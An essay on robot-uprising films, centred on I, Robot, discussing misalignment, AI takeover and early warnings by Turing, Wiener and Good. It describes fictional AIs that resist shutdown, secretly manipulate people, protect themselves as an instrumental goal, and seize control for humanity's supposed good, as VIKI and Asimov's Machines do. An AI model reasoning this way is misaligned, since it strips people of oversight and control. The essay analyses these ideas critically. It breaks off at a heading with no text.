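# Robot-uprising films such as I, Robot: do they warn of creators outdone by their creations?

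## What robot-uprising films are and what happens in them

In a robot-uprising film, machines built to serve people turn against them. The machine may be a robot with arms and legs, a computer that runs a spaceship, or a program loose on a network. The genre is nearly as old as science-fiction cinema, and its films can make a great deal of money. *I, Robot* (2004), in which household robots put American cities under curfew, cost $105–120 million to make and took in $353 million worldwide.

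People have long asked whether robot-uprising films warn of something that could happen to those who build AI. The question has become practical now that companies sell AI systems that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some viewers, including some AI researchers, think the films do warn of this. Others accept the danger but think the films portray it wrongly. A third group complains that killer robots distract from the harm AI already does, and a fourth holds that the robots only ever stood for human beings. All four views rely on claims about what happens in the films, which vary more than their reputation suggests.

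### From *R.U.R.* to 2026

The fear of being outdone by our creations is older than cinema. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to build his creature a mate because their descendants might threaten the human species. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people bans machinery before it can overtake them. The robot uprising itself begins with *R.U.R.*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, the name of a factory. The play introduced the word "robot", which comes from the Czech *robota* (forced labour) and which Čapek credited to his brother Josef. The factory assembles its robots from artificial flesh, much as a car plant assembles cars.

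Later films keep borrowing from the plot of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923). In the English version, the factory's founder set out to make the cheapest possible worker and left out whatever a worker does not need, such as happiness or playing the piano. Helena, who marries the general manager, wishes the robots were more like people, and a company scientist secretly changes the formula for a few hundred of them. Ten years pass. American workers riot and smash the robots, so people arm the robots against the workers, and then governments buy them as soldiers. Newspapers report 700,000 civilians dead in one occupied territory. Robots at Le Havre form an organisation and send a manifesto to robots everywhere. Meanwhile, people have stopped having children. The robots finally kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

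The first famous robot on screen, in *Metropolis* (1927), is a metal woman disguised as a workers' leader. She doesn't rebel. Her inventor wants the city ruined, and she carries out his wish by urging the human workers to smash the machines. In the German film *Master of the World* (1934), a war robot does kill its inventor. The film scholar Paula Murphy, in RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue and taking over* (2024), traces the fear of an AI takeover to films of the 1950s and 1960s. Her example is *The Invisible Boy* (1957), in which the inventor announces "the revolt of the machine" and admits that he should have seen it coming. Murphy's dating looks about right for thinking computers, which were most of the genre's villains from then on, but it is a little late for robots, given the 1934 film.

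The best-known films since then run as follows.

| Film | What the machine was built for | What sets it against people | How the story ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Running a spaceship | The crew plan to disconnect it | It kills four of the five crew; the fifth shuts it down |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Controlling American and allied nuclear weapons | It decides that preventing war means ruling the world | It rules the world |
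| *WarGames* (1983) | Simulating nuclear war, then launching the missiles | It cannot tell a game from a war, and plays to win | It learns that nobody can win, and stops |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Running military defence | It judges all people a threat to its existence | The heroine crushes the robot sent to kill her; the nuclear war still lies ahead |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Serving people as labour | A war between people and machines, after which the machines farm people for energy | The hero beats the programs hunting him; the third film ends in a truce |
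| *I, Robot* (2004) | Running a robot maker's headquarters | It concludes that people need protecting from themselves | A detective and one free-willed robot destroy it |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Showing that its maker can build a conscious machine | It is a prisoner, and its maker plans to replace it | It kills him, leaves its rescuer locked in, and walks out |
| *M3GAN* (2023) | Keeping an orphaned girl company and safe | It treats anyone who upsets the girl as a danger to her | The girl and her aunt destroy the doll; a gadget in the house then switches itself on |
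| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | Sabotage, as a cyberweapon | It slips its makers' control and goes after the world's nuclear arsenals | The heroes trap it on a storage drive |

The 2025 releases were unusual in that most of them leave the audience rooting for a machine. *M3GAN 2.0* brings back the killer doll to fight a worse robot, which the military built from her design. In *Companion*, a man tampers with his robot girlfriend so that she will kill for him, and the audience is likely to be glad when she gets free. *The Electric State* takes place after a war between people and robots, and most of its villains are human. In *Tron: Ares*, a soldier program that disobeys its owner fights another that follows its orders to the letter, and the obedient one is the threat. The 2026 films vary more. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* is closest to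 the old pattern, with a man from the future who recruits the customers of a diner to stop a rogue AI. *Mercy* puts a detective on trial for his life before an AI judge. *Toy Story 5* features a tablet computer that competes with the toys for a child's attention.

Murphy already sees the change in *Atlas* (2024), a Netflix film with a traditional villain, an AI that has overwritten its own programming and led a revolt that caused three million human casualties. The heroine hates AI, but she lets it make her coffee and play chess with her, and she can survive only by opening her mind to the AI in her armoured suit. Murphy ends the RTÉ essay by wondering whether this everyday dependence is the greater threat, since nobody can hunt it down and destroy it.

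### The usual plot, and the films that break it

The films follow roughly the same plot. An ambitious maker builds a machine, and people trust it with something important. Somebody warns them, but they ignore the warning. The machine suddenly turns against them, and in the end the people win.

The maker can be a lone genius, as in *Ex Machina*, but is just as often an army or a company with a product to launch. The makers usually show their trust in the machine by removing people who could have said no. In *WarGames*, many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys during a surprise drill, so the engineers conclude that the officers are the fault in the system and replace them with a computer. In *Colossus*, the President proudly tells the public that the machine is the perfect defence, and its designers have made it so safe from attack that they can't get at it either.

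In most films, the warning is ignored because of who gives it, such as a gloomy detective whose bosses think he is unstable. *R.U.R.* has a better and more uncomfortable version than most later films, because everyone who ignores the warning has a reason. Universities petition for limits on production because they can see that mankind is dying out. The company's shareholders won't hear of it, governments want more robots to keep up their armies, and manufacturers are ordering them "like mad". When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete stop, the scientist tells her that no one has the courage, because having robots do the work is too convenient.

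The sudden turn is mostly a film convention. The defence computer in *The Terminator* decides on extermination in a microsecond, and the robots in *I, Robot* go from carrying shopping to enforcing a curfew more or less overnight. In Čapek's play, the disaster takes a decade and newspapers report every stage. Films seem to speed up the turn simply because a two-hour story needs a moment when things go wrong. A film could be wrong about that speed and still be right about the shareholders, so the five steps need not be equally realistic.

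The human victory is often provisional. One reason is what Murphy calls the "unfinal death", in which an AI that seemed dead comes back. In *2001*, the surviving astronaut disconnects the computer HAL, but a sequel restores it. The gadget at the end of *M3GAN* also suggests the AI could return, which leaves room for another film.

In some films, humans don't win. *Colossus* ends with the computer in charge of the world and its designer swearing that he will never come to love it. *Ex Machina* lets the machine go free, and the play *R.U.R.* leaves the earth to two robots who have fallen in love. In *WarGames*, the computer never rebels, and the heroes save the world by getting it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. In *Her* (2013), the operating systems that people have fallen in love with outgrow them and leave without hurting anyone.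 *The Creator* (2023) reverses the roles, with an American army hunting robots that mostly want to be left alone.

### Outdone in ability and outdone in control

A machine can outdo its creators in ability or in control. It outdoes them in ability when it does their work better than they can, and in control when it acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it. A chess program that beats its programmer every time has outdone him in ability but not in control, because he can still close it.

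Films are gentler when the machines surpass people in ability but stay under their control. In the comedy *Desk Set* (1957), the reference librarians of a television network expect a new computer to take their jobs, but it threatens nothing else. Films in which people lose control of machines that are no smarter than they are are more common than one might think. The computer in *WarGames* is in some ways less intelligent than the teenager who finds it, since he knows the difference between a simulation and a war. It comes close to killing everyone anyway, because the generals have given it control of the missiles and are afraid to unplug it. The robots of *Westworld* (1973), which start killing the visitors to an amusement park, aren't especially intelligent either. HAL falls somewhere between these cases. It runs the ship better than the crew could and kills most of them, but one man with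 access to its circuits can still turn it off.

The rest of the genre tends to combine the two kinds of defeat, being outdone in ability and being overpowered, and *R.U.R.* did so first. Radius, a robot with an unusually good brain, tells Helena that people are weaker and less skilful than robots and do nothing but give orders. He then says he wants to be "master over people", and Čapek treats this wish as though it followed from the robots' superiority. *Colossus* shows the step in between. The American computer and its Soviet twin begin by exchanging simple sums and progress to mathematics that no human being can follow. When the two governments take fright and cut the line, each machine fires a missile. The machines' superior ability worries their makers, but the missiles leave them no choice. *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and the two *Mission: Impossible* films also show both kinds of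 defeat. So does *I, Robot*, whose robots are already doing much of the public's work when they seize the streets. *Ex Machina* shows both without an army, as its machine escapes by understanding two men better than they understand it.

Anyone who calls these films a warning therefore has to say whether they mean a warning about machines surpassing people in ability or about people losing control of them. Evidence that machines now do some job better than people is relevant to ability, but it is little evidence of a loss of control unless we also know what the machines can access and who can switch them off.

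### Some terms from AI research

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The doll in *M3GAN* is a fair example of misalignment. Her maker tells her to protect a child from physical and emotional harm, and has in mind something like a good babysitter, but the doll kills the neighbour. She isn't broken, and for most of the film she follows her instruction. The instruction left out nearly everything a decent person would have taken for granted.

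An *instrumental goal* is something sought because it helps with almost any other aim. Staying switched on is the standard example. The doll doesn't need a love of life to resist the off switch, since she cannot protect anyone while she is in a box. Money, information and freedom from interference are also useful for most aims, so some researchers expect machines with very different purposes to pursue similar instrumental goals.

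*AI takeover* means a lasting loss of human control over the world to AI systems. Few of the films show one. *Colossus* does, and so does *The Matrix*, at least until its truce. A murderous ship's computer or a robot that escapes from one house is a threat on a smaller scale.

The films also tend to assume that somebody wrote the machine's rules. The most prominent AI systems today are built differently. They are language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. The first stage of building one, *pretraining*, uses a very large body of text, including books, websites, computer code, fiction and many plot summaries of *The Terminator*. The model reads a passage and predicts what comes next. A procedure then slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to make the right continuation more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. To predict text well,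 the model has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and how various kinds of characters behave, including robots.

At that point the model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. So the company trains it further on examples of helpful conversations, then lets it attempt tasks and scores the results. The scores may come from people, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Finally, the company may connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let it work through a task in many steps. People call a model used this way an agent.

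A model's makers choose the text, examples and scoring used to train it. They can also write down principles and train the model to follow them. But they don't write its goals line by line, and they can't simply inspect it to see what goals it has learned. They find out mostly by testing how it behaves.

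## I, Robot: why the machine built to protect people turns on them

The makers in *I, Robot* don't think they need to test what goals their machines have picked up. They wrote the rules themselves and built them into every robot they sell. The rules are the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his short stories in the 1940s. In order of priority, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let a human being come to harm.
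2. A robot must obey human beings, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other laws.

The film takes place in Chicago in 2035. U.S. Robotics makes all the robots and is about to put a new model, the NS-5, into homes everywhere. Then Alfred Lanning, who co-founded the company and invented its robots, falls to his death from his office window. The police think he killed himself, but Del Spooner, a detective who hates robots, disagrees because an old man could not have broken the security glass. He suspects Sonny, an unusual NS-5 that he finds hiding in Lanning's laboratory. While interrogating Sonny, he asks whether a robot can write a symphony. Later he suspects Lawrence Robertson, the chief executive. Robots try to kill Spooner twice, but nobody believes him, and his boss takes him off duty.

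The NS-5s then destroy the older robots, pour into the streets and order everyone indoors. Spooner breaks into the company's headquarters with Susan Calvin, its robot psychologist, and they find Robertson strangled. The culprit is VIKI, the computer that runs the building. It has been directing the NS-5s through their link to the company's network. The film makes Robertson look so guilty that a Mind Matters reviewer who had seen it several times still remembered him as the villain (*I, Robot Review, Part 3*, 2024). But Robertson only wanted to sell robots, and VIKI, whose job is to keep people safe, is the only character who wants an uprising.

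### How VIKI gets from the First Law to a curfew

Calvin cannot see how a machine that has to follow the Three Laws could attack anyone. VIKI replies that it is still following them. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The First Law forbids harm through inaction as well as injury, so a robot that sees harm coming must step in.
2. People fight wars and poison the Earth. VIKI forecasts that, left alone, they will wipe themselves out.
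3. Standing by would therefore break the First Law.
4. People will order the robots to stand by, but the Second Law gives way to the First, so those orders don't count.
5. The robots can prevent the disaster only by taking control. Some people will resist, and the robots will have to hurt them, which the First Law also forbids.
6. VIKI concludes that the law is really about humanity. On that reading, it permits hurting some people to save the rest, and even demands it.
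7. So the robots impose a curfew and subdue anyone who fights them.

At the sixth step, VIKI replaces the First Law's "a human being" with "humanity": "To protect humanity, some humans must be sacrificed." Shapiro, in *The Zeroth Law of Robotics and the Robot Unconscious*, identifies this as what Asimov's readers know as the Zeroth Law, though VIKI never uses that name. It outranks the other three laws and forbids a robot to "harm humanity, or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". Narrowing the meaning of "human" can also do damage. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, recalls an Asimov story whose robots commit genocide without breaking the laws because they count only one group of people as human.

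The first five steps of the argument need only the ordinary law, applied to one person at a time, so the change of wording comes surprisingly late. The A.V. Club's *Critics were wrong about the Will Smith “adaptation” of I, Robot* asks whether a robot whose first duty is to prevent harm should stop us from smoking. Such a robot has a reason to take away a man's cigarettes, and probably his motorcycle, and it can ignore his objections. The Zeroth Law therefore explains why VIKI is willing to hurt people, but the original Three Laws already give it grounds for controlling them.

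Without the Zeroth Law, VIKI would be stuck at the fifth step, since it would break the First Law whatever it did. Asimov's robots do get stuck this way. In "Liar!" (1941), Calvin destroys a mind-reading robot by making it see that both answering her and keeping silent will hurt someone. VIKI avoids this by interpreting the law in a way that lets it act.

The NS-5s follow VIKI's commands rather than working any of this out for themselves. According to IMDb's plot notes, they obey her whenever the link is open, which is shown by a red light in the chest. In the street they announce the curfew and tell people who resist, "You have been deemed hazardous; will you comply?"

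VIKI wants the human species to survive, and tells the heroes that robots "will ensure mankind's continued existence". Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, instead recalls *I, Robot* as a film whose machines set out to drive their creators to extinction, which is the plot of *The Terminator*. The difference matters to the film's warning, because someone watching for a machine that hates people would not notice the danger from VIKI until the robots impose the curfew.

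### The same sum, for one life and for the species

Spooner hates robots because one of them once followed a smaller version of VIKI's reasoning. A lorry driver fell asleep and knocked two cars into the water. Spooner was badly hurt in one, and a 12-year-old girl named Sarah was trapped in the other beside her dead grandfather. A passing NS-4, an older robot model, jumped in to help. It calculated that Spooner had a 45% chance of survival and Sarah an 11% chance, so it pulled him out. According to TV Tropes, Spooner says he was begging the robot to save the girl.

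The First Law doesn't determine whom a robot should save when it can save only one of two people, since a human being comes to harm either way. If the robot had treated the two rescues as a tie, the Second Law would have required it to obey Spooner's order to save Sarah. Instead, it compared their chances of survival, 45% for him and 11% for her, and chose him. The Three Laws don't mention probabilities, so the robot disobeyed a direct order based on a criterion it had added itself.

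Spooner tells Calvin that Sarah's 11% chance of survival was "more than enough" and that a human being would have known it. In *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, the philosopher Christopher Grau (2009) asks what exactly Spooner is objecting to. He considers the possibility that the robot miscalculated, because a child has more life ahead of her than a detective and more people who would miss her. But Spooner's chance of survival was 45%, so the calculation would favour Sarah only if her life counted for more than four times as much as his. Her extra years of life don't make up that difference. If she had 70 years ahead of her and Spooner had 45, the robot could expect to save about 8 years by going to her and about 20 by going to him. Grau also thinks this reading is a stretch. Spooner seems to object to the robot calculating at all.

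VIKI does the same kind of sum for everybody. Let *p* be the chance that humanity destroys itself if the robots leave it alone, *N* the number of people alive, and *D* the number who would die in a takeover. If the takeover removed the danger completely, and only lives counted, VIKI should act whenever

*p* × *N* > *D*

The film never gives a figure for *p*, but *N* is so large that even a small *p* would allow millions of deaths. With eight billion people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, the left-hand side is eight million, so a takeover that killed seven million people would still pass the test. VIKI thinks extinction is almost certain, so it would accept nearly any number of deaths.

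The comparison between the rescue and the uprising, which IMDb's notes also make, is clearly intended, but the cases differ in two ways. First, the NS-4 hurt nobody. It could help only one of two people in danger, and most nurses sorting casualties after a crash would make the same choice. VIKI attacks people it could have left alone. Second, the NS-4 could calculate from facts such as injuries, depth and time under water, but there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate the odds of one. Mind Matters asks how VIKI arrived at its numbers and how anyone would "weigh a nuclear bomb against a philanthropist", which the film doesn't explain. VIKI tells Spooner that its logic is undeniable. That may be so, but its argument starts from a forecast that logic alone can't establish.

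### Is VIKI wrong?

Grau accepts VIKI's forecast for the sake of argument and asks what objections remain. He reads VIKI as a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, counting everyone affected. He thinks VIKI is a rather good utilitarian. The film gives no reason to doubt that people are heading for disaster, and one robot says the robots are trying to avoid human losses. Grau suspects that some viewers must wonder what the robots have done wrong.

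Grau is a little generous to the robots when he says that we don't see them kill anyone while they take control. This may be true of what appears on screen, but Robertson lies dead on his office floor, and VIKI has also sent a demolition robot and two lorries full of NS-5s after Spooner. So VIKI will kill people who get in its way. A utilitarian who was certain of the forecast could defend that too, which is a reason to worry about utilitarians with such certainty.

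Grau then considers two objections to utilitarianism. One comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a man able to save either his wife or a stranger. If the man stops to work out whether morality allows him to prefer his wife, he has had, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Spooner's complaint about the NS-4 sounds similar. But Williams was worried that impartial morality requires people to set aside the attachments that make their lives their own. Grau replies that a robot need not have such attachments, and that we may do better not to build robots that do, so he thinks the objection may have little force against a machine.

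Grau thinks the other objection, which concerns the people robots act on, succeeds. He takes it from John Rawls, who complained that utilitarianism treats society as if it were one big person. One person can sensibly accept pain today for a benefit tomorrow. But when a surgeon kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five patients, the man who dies gains nothing. Most of us think this wrongs him, even if it does more good overall, and it wrongs him just as much if the surgeon is a robot. Grau concludes that nobody should build robots that treat human beings in a utilitarian way. Spooner was right to fear robots like VIKI, although his grudge against the NS-4 was a poor reason for it.

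Grau deals with the curfew more quickly. He agrees that people may resent being managed for their own good, but he says much of the resentment comes from suspecting that the managers don't have our interests at heart, whereas VIKI seems to. This answer seems too quick. An adult locked up for his own safety has still lost something, even if his jailer is sincere and well informed. VIKI's curfew also has no end date, since people will presumably be just as capable of war next year.

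The film's answer to the utilitarian sum comes near the end. Sonny has a canister of nanites, microscopic robots that can destroy VIKI, and Calvin is about to fall to her death. Spooner shouts at Sonny to save her. Sonny does, and throws the canister to Spooner, who destroys VIKI. As Mind Matters points out, going straight for VIKI would arguably have saved more people. Grau sees the scene as a repeat of the rescue in the water, this time done the way Spooner wanted. But the scene proves less than it is meant to, because Sonny's choice ends up harming nobody. If Spooner had dropped the canister, Sonny would have saved one woman and left everyone else under guard.

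### What Lanning foresaw

Lanning leaves behind a hologram that answers Spooner's questions if he asks the right ones. In an exchange recorded on IMDb's *I, Robot (2004)* page, Spooner asks whether there is a problem with the Three Laws. The hologram replies that they are perfect, then says they will lead to "only one logical outcome", which is revolution. So Lanning expected VIKI to revolt while working properly, rather than because it had broken down.

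He couldn't say so openly, because VIKI ran the building and watched everything he did. Instead, he built Sonny out of stronger materials than the other NS-5s, left out the link to the network, and gave him the ability to choose whether to follow the Three Laws. He also tried to teach Sonny emotions. Then he made Sonny promise to kill him. A death that looked like a robot's work would bring in Spooner, whose prejudice made him the one detective likely to suspect a machine, and the hologram and a picture planted in Sonny's dreams would lead him to VIKI. He outwits VIKI even after his death, although it controls the building, the robots and most of the country, so in this respect the machine has not outdone its maker in ability.

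Sonny pretends to accept VIKI's argument, taking Calvin hostage and winking at Spooner over her shoulder. When VIKI later asks whether he sees the logic of her plan, he says that he does, but that it seems too heartless. This is an odd rebuttal, because he rejects her conclusion without finding a mistake in her reasoning. The other NS-5s can't reject it while VIKI controls them.

The free machine therefore helps to stop the obedient one, and the film clearly presents this as its moral. A machine can obey the words of a rule and still betray the people who wrote it. In AI research terms, VIKI is misaligned even though it follows the law as it understands it, while Sonny is aligned without having to follow any law. This moral is not much use to engineers, because the freedom that let Sonny reject VIKI's plan would also have let him join it, and it did let him throw Lanning, his creator, out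 of a window. Lanning had no way to test how Sonny would choose, and died before he could find out.

The older robots follow the same Three Laws as the NS-5s, yet they defend Spooner when the NS-5s attack him. So Lanning exaggerated when he said that the laws could lead only to revolution. They led to revolution once a machine that could make forecasts for the whole species could also command every new robot in the country. When Spooner destroys VIKI, the NS-5s immediately return to normal. The company puts them in storage, where Sonny, something like a freed slave, goes to lead them.

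### Asimov's machines reach the same conclusion

Asimov invented the Three Laws partly because he was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. He called the fear behind such stories the Frankenstein complex. He reasoned that engineers would build safeguards into robots, just as knives are made with handles. Most of his robot stories are puzzles about a machine that behaves strangely while obeying the laws, and the characters who fear robots are usually wrong.

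Asimov had thought of VIKI's argument 54 years before the film. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), huge computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and war has stopped. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices small problems. A steel company makes too much steel, a canal is two months late, and a mercury mine falls behind. The Machines don't make mistakes, and experts assure him that nobody could feed them false figures. He decides that members of the Society for Humanity, businessmen who dislike taking instructions from a computer, must be ignoring the Machines' advice on purpose, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

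Susan Calvin, an old woman in this story, tells him not to bother, because nobody can disobey the Machines. The Machines learn how far each manager tends to stray from instructions and allow for it next time. If a manager always makes a tenth less steel than the Machine asks for, it can ask for a ninth more and get the amount needed. The Machines cause the small failures themselves, to ease members of the Society out of positions where they could do damage.

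Calvin rewords the First Law in the same way VIKI does. Because the Machines serve everyone, she explains, the law forbids them to harm humanity as a whole or let it come to harm. She reasons that economic disorder harms humanity most, and that losing the Machines would cause the worst disorder, so they protect themselves first for humanity's sake. Byerley cries "How horrible!" and Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!" Their exchange appeared in a 1950 magazine story that clearly describes self-preservation as an instrumental goal.

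The Machines are much gentler than VIKI. They harm people as little as possible, and only to protect a greater number. One man, for example, loses his factory but gets another job. But their takeover is more complete. A policeman ends VIKI's after about a night, whereas nobody can stop the Machines, and hardly anyone knows they have taken over. They refuse to explain themselves because the truth might make people unhappy.

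Calvin's defence is that humanity never controlled its future. It was always at the mercy of the weather, the economy and war, and now at least something understands those forces. She admits to Byerley that she is guessing. Hers is the best argument for VIKI in either version, but it overlooks that people could study the weather and argue about the economy, sometimes to good effect. The Machines have taken that away by keeping their plans secret.

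Asimov seems to have become less comfortable with the idea. In his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), which gives the Zeroth Law its name, a robot called Giskard lets a villain slowly make the Earth uninhabitable because he believes this will push people to settle the galaxy. He cannot be sure he is right, and the doubt destroys his brain. VIKI has no such doubts, which seems to be the most important difference between Asimov's robots and the film's.

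Critics disagree about how much of Asimov survives in the film. The A.V. Club thinks it honours the spirit of the stories because the solution is a puzzle about what the laws mean. SF Encyclopedia's *I, Robot* entry says the film shows a grasp of his questions about robots but very little understanding of his answers. The encyclopedia has the better case, because the film has Calvin help to destroy a Machine, although in the book she tells the head of the world government to trust them.

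### From *Hardwired* to *I, Robot*

The mismatch arose because the film began as a script that had nothing to do with Asimov. The screenwriter Jeff Vintar says in Screenwriter's Utopia's *Jeff Vintar was Hardwired for I,ROBOT* (2004) that he sold the script, *Hardwired*, to Disney in 1995. It was a murder mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, set on one floor of a high-tech building, in which a dead man's hologram summons a detective and all the suspects are machines. Disney moved the story to a space station, and a later draft replaced the detective with a squad of marines hunting a monster. Fox picked up the original script around 1999 and had Vintar expand the setting to a city.

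Then Fox obtained the rights to Asimov's book and asked whether *Hardwired* could become *I, Robot*. Vintar renamed his heroine, Flynn, after Susan Calvin, changed the company's name, and added the Three Laws. "That is really it," he said. He also took from Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" the scene in which Sonny hides among identical robots, about 50 of them in his script. When Will Smith joined the film as Spooner, the number rose to 1,000, and a second writer, Akiva Goldsman, made the story about saving the world. VIKI replaced a computer called Hector, which had a smiley face. Bullard and Weiss report in *I, Robot Didn’t Actually Start Off as an Isaac Asimov Adaptation* that the studio wanted the change, which Vintar says "still breaks my heart".

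So the film was written as a mystery, not as a considered reply to Asimov or a forecast of what AI would do. A locked-room mystery needs a culprit who seems unable to have committed the crime, and once the Three Laws were in the script, a robot was ideal. VIKI's reading of the First Law solves the puzzle. An argument can still be good if a screenwriter needed it for a plot, but its appearance in a film is no evidence that a real machine would reason that way.

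The film is credited only as "suggested" by Asimov's book. Reviewers were lukewarm, with 57% of the 222 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes positive. Audiences leaving the cinema gave it an A−. Some of Asimov's admirers had hoped for a film of Harlan Ellison's 1978 screenplay, which Asimov praised but nobody produced.

### What people took the film to warn of

On 15 July 2004, the day before *I, Robot* opened in America, a group of AI researchers launched a website called "3 Laws Unsafe", with articles, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list. The group, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was a non-profit founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It wanted to make sure that very capable AI would be humane. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (2004), Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, called the film's release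 "a wonderful chance" to interest more people in the promise and danger of AI. He said that the constraints in the film looked extremely dangerous as an approach to moral AI.

This claim is more modest than a prediction that robots will rise up. The institute worried that people took the Three Laws seriously as a design, and it used the film to show how a short list of rules could go wrong. The announcement was also advertising, since it recommends the institute's own research as the better approach.

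Singer objects more bluntly that the laws are a plot device and that nobody could build them anyway. In Singer's article, the roboticist Daniel Wilson complains that the laws are in English and asks how anyone is supposed to program that. This was a good question in 2009, but it has dated because companies now write principles in English and train language models to follow them. The training only makes a model more likely to follow the principles, so a maker today has to worry about a machine that ignores the rules as well as one that follows them too logically.

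Other viewers think the film is about tyranny. The A.V. Club sees VIKI's speech as influenced by the Patriot Act, the 2001 American law that widened government surveillance after the attacks of 11 September. That is possible, since the Three Laws entered the script only after the spring of 2000, although the murder plot is years older. The Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, calls VIKI's talk of its evolving "understanding" of the laws "totalitarian double-speak". VIKI sounds like a dictator declaring an emergency when it tells people that "some freedoms must be surrendered" to secure their future.

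Freethink's *The real danger in "I, Robot" isn't AI. It's humans* (2025) gives the fullest version of this reading. It points out that U.S. Robotics makes every robot and controls them all from one place. When Spooner asks why the armed forces haven't come, he learns that the Defense Department uses the company's products too. He asks why they didn't hand over the world "on a silver platter", and the answer is "Maybe we did." Freethink concludes that the film warns against monopoly and against people who would take away freedom in the name of safety. It includes supporters of strict AI regulation in the second group, because expensive rules could drive out a large company's competitors and leave that company in charge.

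The part about monopoly is convincing. The older robots show that the Three Laws do little harm without the network, and VIKI could not have imposed a curfew on a country that bought its robots from twenty firms. The part about regulation isn't in the film. U.S. Robotics doesn't owe its position to safety rules, and nobody from the government seems to inspect it. One could just as well conclude that somebody should have stopped the company from connecting every household robot, and the army, to a single computer. Wanting AI to be safe also isn't enough to create an AI like VIKI, because voters can repeal a safety law they dislike, which the people of Chicago can't do with her curfew.

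## The view that the films are a warning to heed

People who call these films a warning claim that they show ways real engineers could lose control of a machine, and that the screenwriters didn't have to invent these from nothing. Mathematicians, who had been reading fiction too, had written about several of these failures before most of the famous films came out. People can hold this view without expecting robots to march through Chicago, and can admit that the films get most of the details wrong, including the time travel, the chrome skeletons and the ease with which one policeman ends a takeover.

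### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, discussed this possibility on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would not take long to overtake us. They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

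The scholar in *Erewhon* who persuades the country to ban machinery argues that machines are evolving much faster than animals and that people already spend their lives feeding and tending them. Nobody in the book fights a robot army, so Turing seems to have expected something slow, closer to Asimov's Machines than to the Terminator. In another 1951 warning, which the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing suggested that we might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought we would still feel "greatly humbled". This worry is about machines outdoing us in ability, so a working off switch would not remove it.

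The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, worried more about the switch. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. He complained that people had used this belief to dismiss Butler. As a counterexample, he described a draughts program that adjusted its own strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

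Wiener thought that such machines "most definitely escape" their makers' complete control. That is too strong, because this machine had outdone its maker only in ability. His argument about speed is better. A machine may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory told to produce as much as possible. Even with a working off switch, it could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

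Wiener compared machines to the magic in old tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. An official from his son's factory then tells him that the machinery has killed the boy and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener concluded that if we start a machine we can't interrupt, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

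Wiener's most alarming example was nuclear war. A learning machine in charge of the missiles would have to practise on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe everybody out. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. Twenty-three years later, *WarGames* depicted almost exactly this machine.

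I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity (Good, 1966). Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and he thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

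Good opened the same paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he wasn't telling anyone to stop. Gizmodo points out that people who repeat his line about the last invention often drop the condition attached to it. Years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had predicted either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and said that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". VIKI could claim to have that aim, so the aim is harder to specify than Good's sentence suggests.

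Ideas also travelled from the scientists to the films. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, as did Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001* credits both men with the breakthrough, in a fictional 1980s, that makes HAL possible. The agreement between scientists and films is less impressive than it first looks because the two were not independent. Turing had read Butler, and Kubrick had talked to Good. But Wiener and Good also gave reasons that don't depend on any story, and the draughts program actually existed.

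### Four ways of losing control

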